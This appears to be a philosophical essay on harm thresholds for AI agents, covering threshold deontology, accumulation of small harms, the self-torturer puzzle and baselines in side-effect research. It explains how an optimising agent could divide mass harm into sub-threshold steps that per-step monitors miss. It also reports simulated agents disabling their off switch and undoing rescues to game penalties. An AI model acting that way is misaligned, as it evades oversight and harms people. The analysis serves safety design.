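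He thinks the trouble arises because the deontologist weighs two things with no common scale: the wrongness that murder has in itself and the badness of its consequences. This is less of a problem for laws because they have aims. A speed limit exists to protect life and limb, which gives legislators a reason to set it within a certain range, even if the exact point they choose in that range is arbitrary.

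Alexander shares the worry about arbitrariness. Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, summarizes Alexander's complaint that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary" additions that rescue deontology from counterexamples. Alexander has also shown how strangely people would have to act near a threshold. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, describes a case where police may torture an innocent person only if 100 lives are at stake. A terrorist has hidden 100 hostages, so the police torture his innocent mother until he reveals where one of them is. Only 99 are then in danger, so the police apparently have to stop. In another case there are 99 hostages, and the police lure a man in a wheelchair close to the bomb to bring the number up to 100.

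Cook replies that the police in the first case should carry on, because saving all 100 hostages justifies the torture from start to finish. (He thinks luring the man is wrong.) This reply depends on the unit of evaluation, since it treats the torture as one continuous act.

Cook also replaces the single threshold with a range. Murder might be forbidden if it saves fewer than 50 people, optional if it saves between 50 and 100, and required if it saves more. To find the ends of the range, he would ask people about many cases and take the points where, on average, their intuitions become unclear and then clear again. He doesn't think this is arbitrary, because moderate deontology is meant to describe common-sense morality. Ellis had said that if everybody agreed on the number 50 but couldn't say why, the agreement would be a mystery rather than an answer. Alexander also wants a deeper explanation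 of why such an intuition should decide anything.

An average can be a poor guide even to what people think. If half of those asked put the cut-off for mass harm at 100 deaths and half at a million, the ordinary average is 500,050 and the average on a logarithmic scale is 10,000, but nobody gave either number. Cook also expects thresholds to vary between cultures, so an agent working in several countries might need a different cut-off in each.

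Ellis's point about two incomparable kinds of value has less force against a ban on mass harm, because 9,999 deaths and 10,000 deaths lie on the same scale. It regains its force if large benefits can override the ban. His demand for a reason for the cut-off still applies fully, and his comparison with the law suggests how to meet it. If the aim is to prevent disasters that would overwhelm a country's hospitals and rescue services, their capacity gives a rough range, and a legislator may choose a round number within it. Someone who wants the number to mark where an agent stops being benevolent has no such aim from which to derive a range.

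Alexander's cases also have counterparts here. If the cut-off is 10,000 deaths, an agent whose plan would kill 10,000 people could move one of them out of danger and then carry out the plan, which would now kill only 9,999.

### A smaller step at the line

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* accepts that thresholds are arbitrary and tries to make them matter less. It is about moral status, which is how much a being's interests count. Many philosophers think that a being with enough of some capacity, such as rational agency, has a much higher moral status than a being with slightly less. In the paper's example, the threshold is at degree 5 of the capacity. On the usual view, a being at degree 4 has a moral status of 4 and a being at degree 6 has a status of 10, though their capacities differ by only two degrees.

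The paper instead proposes that beings just above and just below the threshold should differ only moderately in status, and that any large difference between beings on opposite sides should depend on how far they are from it. Erring on the side of caution is not enough. It helps when it is unclear whether a being has the higher status, but it does not justify the size of the jump in status at the threshold.

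For mass harm, this would mean responding to 9,999 deaths almost as severely as to 10,000, and much more severely to 100,000 than to 1,000. The ramp on the logarithmic scale meets both requirements because it has no jump and the difference in response to two harms grows with the ratio between them.

As the paper acknowledges, anyone who accepts these principles must give up at least one of two claims about moral status, that all persons have equal status or that every person ranks far above every animal. Persons just above the threshold can rank only moderately above the animals just below it, so if all persons are equal, every person can rank only moderately above those animals. A pass-or-fail criterion for mass harm combines two similar claims, that all mass harms disqualify an agent equally and that no smaller harm disqualifies it at all. The paper's argument would require giving up at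 least one of these too. Designers could grade agents instead of passing or failing them, but a grade does not naturally express an absolute ban. If an agent can make up for a slightly worse grade with large benefits elsewhere, mass harm is weighed against other considerations rather than ruled out.

### What a stipulated number settles

Writing θ = 10,000 into the criterion removes the vagueness of "mass harm" from the text, but other vague words may remain. Williams points out that when someone contracts to install a water pipe safely, the vagueness of "safe" can make it unclear whether they kept their promise. The word "caused" can create the same problem in a rule about deaths that an agent caused. If the agent clearly caused 9,999 deaths and it is unclear whether it caused one more, it is also unclear whether it did mass harm, even though the threshold is exact.

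A precise threshold can also be arbitrary. Asgeirsson reports an argument by the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott about a law that requires prosecution "within a reasonable time". Courts will sooner or later try one defendant and release another whose case is almost identical. A fixed number of days would make the law more predictable, but it might not reflect the reasons for having the law. Similarly, if the threshold for mass harm is 10,000 deaths, an agent that kills 9,999 people to save money stays below it, while one that kills 10,000 to save a million lives crosses it.

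An exact number still has practical advantages. Designers and examiners can apply the same rule, and nobody can move the cut-off after a disaster to excuse the agent. A voting age has the same advantages and does little harm to those who just miss it, because a 17-year-old can vote within a year. Someone who defends a cut-off of 10,000 deaths on these grounds has to explain why an agent that has killed 9,999 people should be treated like one that has killed nobody. The cut-off would be easier to defend if lower figures also had consequences, for example if operators had to suspend an agent after 1,000 deaths and withdraw it permanently after 10,000.

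## Why passing at every step does not protect the whole sequence

Even an exact threshold limits only one unit of evaluation at a time. If the unit is a single act, an agent can kill 9,999 people today and another 9,999 tomorrow without crossing the threshold. The agent in charge of the water supply did this on a smaller scale, with 300 decisions that killed 40 people each. The same can happen with any threshold or allowance per act.

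Suppose that harm adds, so that two acts together do as much harm as the first plus the second:

H(a₁, a₂) = H(a₁) + H(a₂)

Suppose also that the criterion allows each act a fixed amount of harm, c, which is greater than zero and less than θ. An agent that does exactly this much at every step has done n × c after n steps, and

n × c > θ whenever n > θ ÷ c

Since c is greater than zero, θ ÷ c is finite, and an agent that continues long enough will take more than θ ÷ c steps. With 40 deaths per decision and a threshold of 10,000, θ ÷ c is 250. The 250th decision brings the total to exactly 10,000, which already counts as mass harm, and the 251st raises it above the threshold.

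Lowering the harm allowed per act only delays mass harm. If each act may kill one person, reaching the threshold takes 10,000 acts. An official who makes one such decision a week would need 192 years, but a program that makes 1,000 a day would need ten days.

Requiring the agent to pass in every situation doesn't limit the total harm either. An examiner might prove, for each situation the agent could be in, that its next act will do less harm than θ. All these proofs could be correct while the death toll grew without limit, because each proof is about only one act. Inferring that a whole has some property because all its parts have it is called the fallacy of composition, and an example is concluding that a wall must be light because every brick in it is light.

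The only fixed allowance that avoids the problem is zero, which bans all harm. A shrinking allowance can also work. If the first act may kill up to 5,000 people, the second 2,500, the third 1,250 and so on, the total never reaches 10,000. But such a rule no longer judges each act separately, because the allowance depends on how many acts came before.

Conversely, an agent that passes as a whole also passes at every step if no act can have negative harm, because a sequence with a total below θ then can't contain an act at or above θ. This no longer holds if H subtracts lives saved. An agent that kills 20,000 people in one act and saves 15,000 in the next has a total of 5,000, so it passes as a whole but fails at the first step.

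### When only the worst act counts

Some ways of combining harms do carry "less than θ" over from the parts to the whole. The simplest gives a sequence the harm of its worst act:

H(a₁, …, aₙ) = max H(aᵢ)

If the harm of a sequence is measured by its most harmful step, an agent that passes at every step also passes as a whole, however long it runs, because the largest of several numbers below θ is also below θ. By this measure, the 300 decisions about the water supply have a harm of 40.

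This makes the proof work by leaving most of the deaths out of the count. An agent that kills 9,999 people a year for fifty years gets a lower harm score than one that causes a single accident with 10,000 deaths and never harms anyone again. Almost no one who worries about mass harm would rank them that way.

The measure suits emergency planners, since 40 deaths a month will never fill a country's hospitals, but it has little to do with whether an agent is benevolent. Averaging the harm over all acts also ensures that a sequence passes if every step does, but it gives worse results because harmless acts dilute the harmful ones. An agent that kills 30,000 people in one act and then performs three harmless acts averages 7,500 deaths per act.

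### Acts that are harmless apart

So far the harm of two acts has been the sum of their separate harms. Acts can also interact. Suppose an agent runs a country's electricity grid. One week it takes the hospitals' backup generators out of service for repairs, and the next week it switches off the grid for six hours to replace some equipment. The deaths depend on the combination:

| | Grid on | Grid off |
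|---|---|---|
| Generators ready | 0 | 0 |
| Generators out of service | 0 | 12,000 |

An examiner who assesses each act as if the other had not happened will find no harm in either. Judging the second act in context reveals the harm, because switching off the grid while the generators are out of service kills 12,000 people. A criterion that covers every situation should already require this, since a situation includes its history. But this works only if the examiner knows about the generators. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) found in simulated tasks that a judge who saw an AI agent's steps one at a time missed many violations that a monitor following the whole sequence detected.

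Context gives each act the harm it adds to what came before, and these additions sum to the true total:

H(a₁, …, aₙ) = Σ [ H(a₁, …, aᵢ) − H(a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) ]

The total is now right, but the criterion still compares only each separate addition with θ. It therefore catches an interaction that causes its harm all at once but can miss one that builds up gradually. Suppose a factory discharges a poison that collects in a lake, and k discharges together kill 100 × k² people.

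| Discharge | Deaths it adds | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 100 |
| 2nd | 300 | 400 |
| 10th | 1,900 | 10,000 |
| 50th | 9,900 | 250,000 |
| 51st | 10,100 | 260,100 |

Someone who tests each discharge in clean water will expect 100 deaths every time. If they tested in the actual lake instead, they would see the number rise, but they would not find a violation until the 51st discharge, by which time a quarter of a million people would already have died.

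When harms simply add together, knowing the context does not change what a single act adds. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (2021) discusses a variant of Parfit's torturers case from *Reasons and Persons*. A thousand people are about to suffer eight hours of pain from natural causes, as intense as 999 imperceptible shocks combined. One man can press a button that gives each of them one more such shock. If he does, they end up exactly as they would if he had joined 999 other torturers. An examiner who knows all this but asks only what his act adds will still find one imperceptible shock per person.

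Context also makes the verdict depend on the order of the acts. In the hospital example, the criterion attributes all 12,000 deaths to switching off the grid. If the agent had switched off the grid before stopping the generators, stopping the generators would have been the forbidden act. If a storm cuts the power instead, the agent's only act is the repair work, which harmed nobody at the time. Whether the repair was acceptable then depends on how likely a storm was, which the risk limit covers.

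### Fifty steps at 9,999

An agent that optimises, meaning that it looks for the act with the greatest gain, makes accumulation much worse. Suppose that each step brings a gain g(h) that rises with the harm h. The agent does not have to want anyone's death for this to be so. Cheaper filters save money and cost lives, and cheaper ones still save more money and cost more lives. If the steps don't affect one another, the agent's task is to

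maximise g(h₁) + g(h₂) + … + g(hₙ), with every hᵢ < θ

Nothing in this problem links one step to another, so the agent does best by going as far as it can each time. With a threshold of 10,000 and deaths in whole numbers, that is 9,999 at every step. Fifty steps make

50 × 9,999 = 499,950 deaths

and the agent has passed fifty times. An agent that paid no attention to the threshold and happened to cause 40 deaths at each step would have killed 2,000. Both satisfy the criterion, although the first has killed about 250 times as many people.

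Optimisation also removes most of the protection against single large harms. Suppose the most profitable plan would kill 60,000 people in one act. The criterion forbids it, but if the plan can be divided, the agent can carry it out in seven steps that each kill fewer than 10,000. The same number of people die, and the agent loses only the time the extra steps take.

These results depend on the gain rising up to the threshold. If the savings run out once the cuts kill 3,000 people per step, the agent will stop there, and fifty steps will kill 150,000. Uncertainty about the death toll reduces the total less. If the agent's forecasts of deaths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500 and it is allowed a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold at each step, it will aim for about 8,840 deaths per step, and fifty steps will still kill about 442,000.

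Designers who know the number of steps can lower the limit for each step to keep the total below the threshold. To keep total deaths below 10,000 over fifty steps, they must limit each step to 199 deaths. If the agent can take 5,000 steps, the limit falls to one death per step. But designers rarely know the number of steps in advance, and often the agent determines it.

### One act or three hundred

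The verdict on the water agent also depends on how we divide up its conduct. Suppose it made one decision a month for 25 years.

| Unit | Number of units | Deaths per unit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | 300 | 40 | Passes |
| One annual budget | 25 | 480 | Passes |
| One savings programme | 1 | 12,000 | Fails |

All three descriptions are accurate. The same choice of description arises for the Sunday drive that Sinnott-Armstrong says harms nobody. A year of driving is also something the driver does, and its emissions may be large enough to matter even if those from one drive are not.

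A per-step criterion forbids very little unless it specifies what counts as a step, because an agent that benefits from dividing a harm into small steps can usually do so. If a factory vents gas for an hour and kills 12,000 people, its log might record one release or twelve five-minute releases that killed 1,000 people each. Anyone can divide a harm that builds up over time into pieces that are all below θ. An explosion is harder to divide, but a report can still list the dead in each district as a separate incident, much as local disaster reports can record one earthquake as a hundred small disasters.

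Possible rules for what counts as one act each leave a gap. Grouping everything that belongs to one plan catches the agent that deliberately splits a massacre into seven parts. It misses the water agent if that agent never planned further ahead than its next saving. Grouping acts that are less than a month apart invites an agent to wait 31 days. (Cook's defence of the police who torture the terrorist's mother, which treats the torture as one act, would be weaker if they stopped for a week after the first hostage.)

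Incidents raise the same problem as acts. California's law refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. If a model helps someone poison 30 people in one city and another 30 in a second city the next day, whether the total exceeds the threshold depends on whether the two poisonings are one incident. Grouping harms by their cause seems natural here, and it would make the poisonings one incident. Applied consistently, that rule becomes a whole-policy criterion, because an agent's policy is a common cause of everything the agent does.

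A unit wide enough to include every slow catastrophe will also include some ordinary and useful services. Suppose a program that helps to run a hospital makes mistakes that kill two patients a week. One copy will take 96 years to reach 10,000 deaths. If a thousand hospitals use the program and all the copies count as one agent, it will take five weeks. The program may save far more people than it kills, in which case whether it crosses the threshold depends on the baseline.

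### The self-torturer

In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn published the best-known model of a single agent in this predicament, *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (reprinted in a 1994 collection of his essays). In it, a man agrees to wear a medical device that sends electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and neighbouring settings differ so little that he can't feel the difference. At the start of each week he may try all the settings, after which the dial goes back to where it was. He can then leave it there or advance it by one and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it back.

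He always seems to have a good reason to advance, because the next setting feels the same as the present one and he will be $10,000 richer. This reason applies equally at settings 0 and 800, so he will apparently reach the top after just over 19 years, with $10 million. By then he will be in such pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

Neither ignorance nor a change of mind explains his situation, since he can sample the final setting in the first week and wants the same things throughout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) traces the trouble to preferences that form a loop:

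setting 0 < setting 1 < … < setting 1,000 < setting 0

Here "<" means he likes the setting on the left less. Such preferences are intransitive, so he can't rank the settings from best to worst. Economists distrust such loops because they make people easy to exploit. In the encyclopedia's example, a man prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A. He pays a dollar for each of three swaps and ends up with the computer he started with.

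### Indifference that does not carry over

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce described the underlying structure in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). His example is someone who prefers coffee with one lump of sugar to coffee with five. Luce imagines 401 cups, the first with one lump and each later cup with a hundredth of a lump more than the one before. The drinker can't taste the difference between any cup and the next, and so is indifferent between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

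A semiorder represents this with a number u(x) for the value of each option and a fixed margin δ:

x is better than y if u(x) ≥ u(y) + δ

If the values differ by less than δ in either direction, the person is indifferent. "Better than" is transitive under this rule, since two gaps of at least δ add up to more than δ, but indifference is not. If δ is 10 and three options are worth 100, 94 and 88, the person is indifferent between the first and second and between the second and third, but the first is better than the third because it is worth 12 more.

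A per-step threshold has the same form. Let u be minus the number of people the agent has killed so far, and let δ be θ. By this criterion, one state of the world is better than another if the agent has killed at least 10,000 fewer people in it. A per-step test compares each state only with the next, and as long as the agent passes, neither state in each pair counts as better than the other. The agent can pass every test no matter how many people it kills between the first state and the last.

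The self-torturer's ranking of settings by comfort is a semiorder, but his overall preferences are not, because they form a loop and "better than" can never loop in a semiorder. The loop arises because, when two settings feel the same, he prefers the one that pays more.

Luce's structure also shows how the man can tell apart two neighbouring settings that feel the same to him, by comparing each with a distant third setting. Suppose he notices a change only when two settings are at least 60 apart. Settings 0 and 1 then feel the same, but setting 60 feels worse than setting 0 and no worse than setting 1.

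### Where to stop

Quinn thought the self-torturer should choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and stick to it. This is hard to reconcile with the usual theory of rational choice. As Chrisoula Andreou explains in *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, under that theory it is irrational to forgo something you would prefer, all things considered. If the self-torturer has planned to stop at setting 25, he still prefers setting 26 when he reaches 25, and nothing prevents him from choosing it.

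Michael Bratman tried to use regret to justify sticking to the plan. A man who abandons his plan to stop at setting 25 has no reason to expect that he will keep any later plan, so he should expect to go all the way to 1,000 and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, don't see why a rational person should expect this. The last setting is plainly unacceptable, which gives him a good reason to stop before it. If he goes on to 26 and stops there, he has more money than he planned and feels no different, and it is hard to say what he did wrong.

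Plans also have a practical problem. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, points out that someone at setting 0 has never lived with severe, permanent pain or with a fortune. He cannot learn where the good stopping points are by trying each setting for a moment, so any plan he makes at the start will be little better than a guess.

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution rests on what they call vague projects, which have no definite point of completion. Writing a book is one. The author must spend many hours writing, but no particular minute is necessary. Whenever she is tempted to read one more newspaper article, she could read it and still finish the book. If she acts on that reasoning every time, she will never finish. She has then acted irrationally over the whole period, although no single decision to read an article was irrational. Tenenbaum and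 Raffman call this "top-down irrationality".

In their account, a vague project creates a requirement that applies to the whole period and permissions that apply to single moments. The author must do enough work overall. At any moment she may work even if she would rather do something else, but she usually doesn't have to. The self-torturer has two such projects, making a decent amount of money and living a life relatively free of pain. He must complete both acceptably, so he may stop turning the dial at any setting that achieves this, and he doesn't need to choose one beforehand.

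They also hold that the same step can be right on its own and wrong as part of a series. Barry has chronic back pain, exactly as bad as the self-torturer's pain at one of the dial's settings. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. Barry should presumably accept, even if a self-torturer with the same pain ought to stop. A test based only on the present pain and offer would give the same result for both men. In another variation, the self-torturer forgets each turn of the dial and blames his pain on an accident. He seems rational at every step, however badly he ends up. An examiner who doesn't know what an agent did earlier is in much the same position as this self-torturer.

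For a ban on mass harm, this account supports judging the whole sequence, but it gives little help to someone who has to decide which act to block. If no particular turn of the dial is forbidden, an automatic safeguard that checks one act at a time will never identify an act to block. An exact threshold makes the decision easier. Tenenbaum and Raffman contrast the book with buying milk on the way home past seven shops. No shop is special at the outset, but someone who has passed six without buying milk has to stop at the seventh. Similarly, the water agent has to stop after 249 decisions and 9,960 deaths, provided that somebody has kept count. If "mass" is left vague, there may be no point at which the agent has to stop.

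### Whether some step was a mistake

In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson defends the usual theory of choice. In his view, the claim that every turn of the dial is worth $10,000 is like the claim that removing one grain never destroys a heap. The claim about the dial sounds right for each turn but is false for at least one.

He supports this with a version in which all the values are exact. Each turn adds 5 units of value in money, while the disvalue of the pain grows by about a third each time. The tenth turn adds a little over 4 units of disvalue, less than the money is worth, but the eleventh adds nearly 6, so a rational person stops at setting 10. From setting 16 on, the self-torturer would be worse off than if he had never started. In real life, people's preferences are less exact, so the best setting becomes a range, and the self-torturer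 should stop somewhere within it.

Arithmetic supports Elson's view. If values add up and the last setting is worse than the first, the turns of the dial did more harm than good on average, so at least one turn must have done more harm than good. Budolfson compares this with the economics of pollution, where a society benefits from the first units of an industry's emissions and loses from the later ones, and nobody doubts that there is a best level in between.

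*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) also objects to Tenenbaum and Raffman that an interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague. People want less pain rather than more, and don't aim at some vague level that counts as enough. The same is surely true of deaths, since nobody who wants an agent to avoid mass harm is indifferent to the first few thousand.

The theory that Elson defends has an awkward consequence. Budolfson imagines someone who starts at the best setting and gets a single chance to go one higher. Accepting looks reasonable, because the extra pain seems insignificant and the extra $10,000 does not, but if that setting really is the best one, he ought to refuse. Andreou's more recent proposal, which Budolfson discusses, allows the preference for the next setting at every point and adds a second ranking, of categories such as "fantastic" and "terrible". On this proposal, a rational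 person must end up in the best category available, even though there will always be another setting that he would have preferred. Elson leaves open what could justify turning down $10,000 if two settings truly feel the same, and he finds it hard to see an answer.

Even if his solution is right, it doesn't apply to a per-step threshold. It depends on a rational person weighing the gain and harm of each turn and at some point finding that the harm is greater. A threshold criterion skips this weighing and counts 40 deaths the same as none, in the 300th decision as in the first, so it would let the self-torturer turn the dial to the end. An agent that gave every death full weight at every step would probably have rejected the first cheaper filter without needing a threshold.

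### A single owner

Andreou argues in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005) that environmental damage can occur without any conflict of interest. When the separate effects are negligible, one person or a united group can ruin their own surroundings by following informed and understandable preferences that happen to be intransitive. People often explain the damage as a conflict instead. Each fishing fleet keeps the whole profit from its extra catch and shares the loss of fish with its rivals, so all of them take too much. Putting one agent in charge of all the boats would remove the rivalry, but that agent could still deplete the stock by following intransitive preferences.

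In *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (University of Reading, 2026), Elson applies the puzzle to climate policy. Governments face it, as drivers do. If one medium-sized country slightly reduces its flights, the climate will hardly change, but a regional airport may close and people will lose their jobs. Each such measure seems to do more harm than good when judged alone, and Elson thinks judging it that way is a mistake.

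He would stop turning the dial at £50,000 and an occasional ache in the arm, though he thinks £40,000 or £60,000 would be just as reasonable. A 2°C limit on global warming is similarly arbitrary, since nothing in the science rules out a slightly higher or lower figure. He argues that people should still keep to the limit once they have agreed on it. Keeping to it is harder than leaving a dial alone, because much of the world's food, energy and medicine still depends on fossil fuels, so nobody can simply stay at setting 0.

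## The baseline against which harm is compared

At setting 800, the self-torturer is in agony compared with setting 0, but he feels no worse than he did at 799. How much the dial has harmed him depends on which two settings one compares. The same is true of any agent's conduct, because harm is a difference between two states of the world:

H = value of the baseline − value of the result

Damage already included in the baseline does not count toward H. If the baseline shifts to include new damage as it occurs, an agent can do a great deal of harm while H stays small, even if everyone agrees on the harm measure and the threshold.

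Computer scientists studied this choice closely between 2018 and 2023, in work on side effects, the unnecessary damage an agent does while carrying out a task. Their usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for changing the world from the agent's reward:

total reward = r − β · d(sₜ; s′ₜ)

Here r is the reward for the task, sₜ is the state after t steps and s′ₜ is the baseline state. The function d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A high enough reward can outweigh a penalty, but not a ban. Marklund and colleagues point out that research on side effects uses the baseline to measure and limit an agent's impact, whereas they use theirs to judge its performance. Experiments with penalties still show how agents respond to different baselines.

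### Three baselines and one river

Write N(s) for the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step. Researchers have mainly compared three baselines:

| Baseline | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s′ₜ = s₀ | The world when the agent began |
| Inaction | s′ₜ = Nᵗ(s₀), which applies N t times | The world now if the agent had never acted |
| Stepwise inaction | s′ₜ = N(sₜ₋₁) | The world now if the agent had skipped only its last act |

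Suppose an agent diverts 1% of a river's remaining flow at each step, and the criterion forbids a loss of 5%. After 100 steps, 0.99¹⁰⁰ or about 37% of the original flow is left. The agent passes all 100 tests under the stepwise baseline but fails at the sixth step under the starting-state baseline. Later steps also take less water than earlier ones, and the hundredth takes only 0.37% of the original flow.

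Now add a drought that removes another 0.5% of the flow at each step, whatever the agent does. After 100 steps, 22.2% of the original flow is left, and the baselines give very different figures for the harm:

| Baseline | Flow in the baseline | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 100% | 77.8% |
| Inaction | 60.6% | 38.4% |
| Stepwise inaction | 22.4% | 0.2% |

The starting-state baseline attributes the drought's harm to the agent, and the stepwise baseline leaves out 99 of the agent's 100 acts. The inaction baseline seems the fairest here, but it also has problems.

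### Taking away the sushi

If the baseline is the starting state, every later change counts against the agent, including changes it didn't cause. About 400,000 of the 50 million people on the water agent's network die each year from all causes. With a threshold of 10,000 deaths, the agent would fail on the tenth day without having done anything. To stay below the threshold, it would have to prevent deaths from old age and car crashes.

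Krakovna and colleagues call this kind of meddling interference, and they tested for it in a small simulated restaurant. A conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square each time the agent acts, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there just as quickly with or without knocking the dish off the belt, so even a weak penalty can determine its route.

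The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 rounds. The researchers tried eight values of β for each penalty, kept the best value and averaged the results over 20 training runs. They scored the agents on a scale where 1 is the best possible conduct and 0 is the conduct they wanted to avoid. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline and a penalty for lost options, agents took the sushi away because letting the person eat it would have put more states out of reach, and they scored 0. With either inaction baseline, agents scored close to 1.

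*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later gave interference a formal definition. An agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy does better than the default policy, such as doing nothing, when the task reward is removed and only the reward or penalty meant to prevent side effects remains. In the paper's version of the restaurant, an agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible took the sushi in every round. When the reward covered only tasks that would have remained possible by default, the agent never took it. An approximate version, which used a neural network and could handle larger problems, interfered 0.64 times per round without the default policy and 0.05 times with it.

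An agent that tries to prevent all change may also interfere in welcome ways. It might stop a flood as readily as it takes someone's lunch to keep it from being eaten. But a ban on causing mass harm does not require the agent to prevent such harm, and the starting-state baseline adds that requirement.

### Putting the vase back

The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. This causes a problem when that outcome is bad. In a second test by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. Many agents took the vase off the belt, collected the points and then put it back to break, which the researchers call offsetting.

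Without a penalty, agents scored 0.98 in this test. Adding one based on relative reachability, the measure of lost options, brought the score down to 0 when later options counted for less. The results for that penalty in the two tests were:

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent takes it away | Agent saves it |
| Inaction | Agent leaves it alone | Agent saves it, then puts it back |
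| Stepwise inaction | Agent leaves it alone | Agent saves it |

The agent stopped offsetting when the penalty counted only irreversible losses, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty. The incentive to offset therefore depends on the harm measure as well as the baseline.

If harm is measured against a baseline of inaction, a ban on mass harm may allow an agent to undo its good work, though it gives the agent no reason to. An agent that saves 20,000 people from a flood could later kill 29,999 others and still be only 9,999 deaths worse than the baseline. The same arithmetic applies to the hospital program that kills two patients a week by mistake. If it also saves five, three more people survive each week than would without it, so it never reaches the threshold. Many people would accept this for the hospital but be appalled by it for the flood. To treat the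 two cases differently, a criterion would need a rule about which rescues can offset which deaths.

The inaction baseline also describes a world that nobody can observe, and chance makes that world harder to describe. Suppose an earthquake has a 10% chance of killing 50,000 people, whatever the agent does. The baseline then contains 5,000 deaths on average. If the earthquake happens, an examiner who compares the actual toll with that average will wrongly attribute 45,000 deaths to the agent.

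One solution is to hold luck fixed and compare the world in which the earthquake happened with the same world without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues favour this in their 2020 paper but do not see how to do it outside a simulation. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, prefer to compare probabilities, averaging over chance both with and without the agent. Their approach suits a world where small acts have unpredictable consequences, like the trip to the supermarket that changes who is born, because holding luck fixed makes little sense if any act can change which storms occur. Comparing probabilities also fits a criterion that already has a risk limit.

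### Comparing each act with doing nothing

The stepwise baseline was meant to remove both bad incentives. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced it, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant in a revision of their 2018 paper. The baseline compares the state after the agent's latest act with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at that step. Both states include natural changes up to that step and the effects of the agent's earlier acts, so the agent is penalized for each act only once, when it performs it, and gains nothing by undoing a rescue later.

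Turner and colleagues combined this baseline with a measure called attainable utility preservation. It asks how much an act changes the agent's ability to achieve goals other than its task:

penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest expected discounted reward the agent could get under goal i by taking action a in state s and then acting optimally, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The designers scale the sum over all the extra goals and subtract it from the task reward.

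The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses. If it counted only losses, an agent about to be shut down could disable its off switch without a penalty, because staying on only increases what it can achieve. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with an inaction baseline disabled the switch when the penalty for changes in options or abilities counted only decreases, but not when it counted every change.

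Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, with a crate that could get stuck in a corner, a person pacing up and down, an off switch, a vase on a belt and a pallet moving towards a person. They usually gave the agent 30 random extra goals. The goals didn't have to describe the damage the agent should avoid, and as few as five were enough to make it behave carefully.

The simplest version of the agent still disabled its off switch because its penalty compared disabling the switch at once with waiting one step. The agent had two steps in which to act before it shut down, so if it did nothing at the first, it could still disable the switch at the second. For a goal that rewards staying on, with a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at once was worth 250 and waiting one step was worth 249. The penalty was therefore 1, whereas a comparison with shutting down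 would have made it 250.

An agent that kills 12,000 people by opening a dam today could benefit in the same way. If the baseline is a world in which it opens the dam a day later, its act has shortened each victim's life by one day. To avoid this, the baseline has to be a world in which the agent does not act later either.

Delayed harm needs similar treatment to the vase put on a conveyor belt. By the time a vase dropped from a tall building hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing. Researchers therefore simulate how the two states being compared would develop with the agent idle. Turner and colleagues did this up to the ninth step, which misses anything later. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later steps, giving distant ones less weight.

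Lindner and colleagues object that simulating a future in which the agent does nothing after an act can also make a harmless act look dangerous. For example, an agent that jumps will land badly if the simulation has it do nothing in mid-air. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead, which would bring the comparison closer to judging the whole policy.

Each diversion permanently lowers the river's flow by 1%. Even if a simulation predicts this correctly every time, each new comparison still starts from the flow left by the previous diversion.

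### The open door

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues changed their minds about offsetting and argued that agents should often undo what they have done. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase.

With a stepwise baseline and a simulated future, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it later closes the door. After the agent has gone outside, doing nothing will let the vase break, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never opened the door and the vase is intact, which gives the agent a reason to go back and shut it.

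The stepwise baseline, which compares each act with what would happen if the agent did nothing at that point, is a serious weakness in a criterion for mass harm. Suppose an agent starts a leak at a chemical plant that will kill 9,000 people unless somebody closes a valve. Starting the leak is sub-threshold harm. If the agent then walks past the valve, it does no further harm by this baseline, because those people would die if it did nothing. Most people would blame a person who behaved like this for the 9,000 deaths both for starting the leak and for letting it run.

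Krakovna and colleagues distinguish two kinds of undoing by whether the effect being undone is part of the task. The agent takes the vase off the belt to keep it intact, so it should not put the vase back. It opens the door only to get to the shop, so it can close the door afterwards. They suggest using the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back.

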